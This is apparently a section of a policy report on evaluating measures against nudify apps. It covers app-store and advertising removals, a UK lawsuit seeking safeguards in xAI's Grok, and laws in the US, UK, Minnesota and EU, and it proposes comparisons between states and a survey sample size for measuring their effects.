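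In ISD's searches, nudify apps became much harder to find in the app stores between March and June 2026. But ISD did not measure whether fewer people made fakes. Someone who already had an app could presumably keep using it, and someone who found none might try a website.

Measuring the effect of removing advertisements is also difficult. ISD's count of nudify advertisements on Facebook and Instagram is a single total for April to July 2025, so it cannot show whether the advertisements became rarer after the platforms' owner, Meta, announced action against nudify apps in June. Researchers would need weekly counts, along with the numbers of new and returning visitors to the advertised tool. If advertising mainly brings in newcomers, removing it should reduce the number of new visitors much faster than the number of returning ones.

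Lawsuits have not yet provided a usable test either. In *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the British MP Jess Asato asked a court in July 2026 to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. X had already restricted Grok several times by then, so simply comparing the periods before and after the claim would not isolate the claim's effect.

### Laws that take effect on different dates

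New laws are more promising, because they apply in some places and not in others.

| Date | Place | Change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | US | Publishing intimate images without consent, including fakes, became a federal crime |
| February 2026 | UK | Making or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult became an offence |
| May 2026 | US | Platforms had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request |
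| May 2026 | Minnesota | The state became the first in the US to ban nudify apps |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | A ban on AI systems that make such images took effect |

WIRED reported the two changes of May 2026 and added that nudify apps have kept spreading despite such laws. The apps might have spread faster without the laws, so their continued spread doesn't show that the laws failed. In September, Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images, so researchers will have trouble separating the effects of those measures from the effects of the offence created in February.

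The EU ban on nudification apps took effect in 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), too recently for anyone to have measured its effects. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), it covers selling these systems, using them and putting them into service, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the same day, providers of older AI systems had to start marking their output as AI-made. Comparing the EU with other countries cannot separate the effects of the two rules, because both apply only in the EU.

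Comparing Minnesota with its neighbours gives a clearer test of a state ban. The federal removal rule began in the same month, but it applies in every state, so it should affect them all about equally. If the share of teenagers who made a fake fell from 2% to 1% in Minnesota and stayed at 2% in Wisconsin, the state ban would be a plausible cause. Surveying teenagers would be better than counting visits to nudify websites, because someone in Minnesota can use a VPN to appear to be elsewhere.

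To have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to survey about 5,400 teenagers in each state before the ban and another 5,400 in each afterwards. Careless answers would distort the result less than in a single survey, because they should raise the figures in both states by about the same amount and largely cancel out. Researchers can no longer survey Minnesota teenagers before the ban, but they could ask them to recall what they did then, or start now in a state that is still considering a ban.
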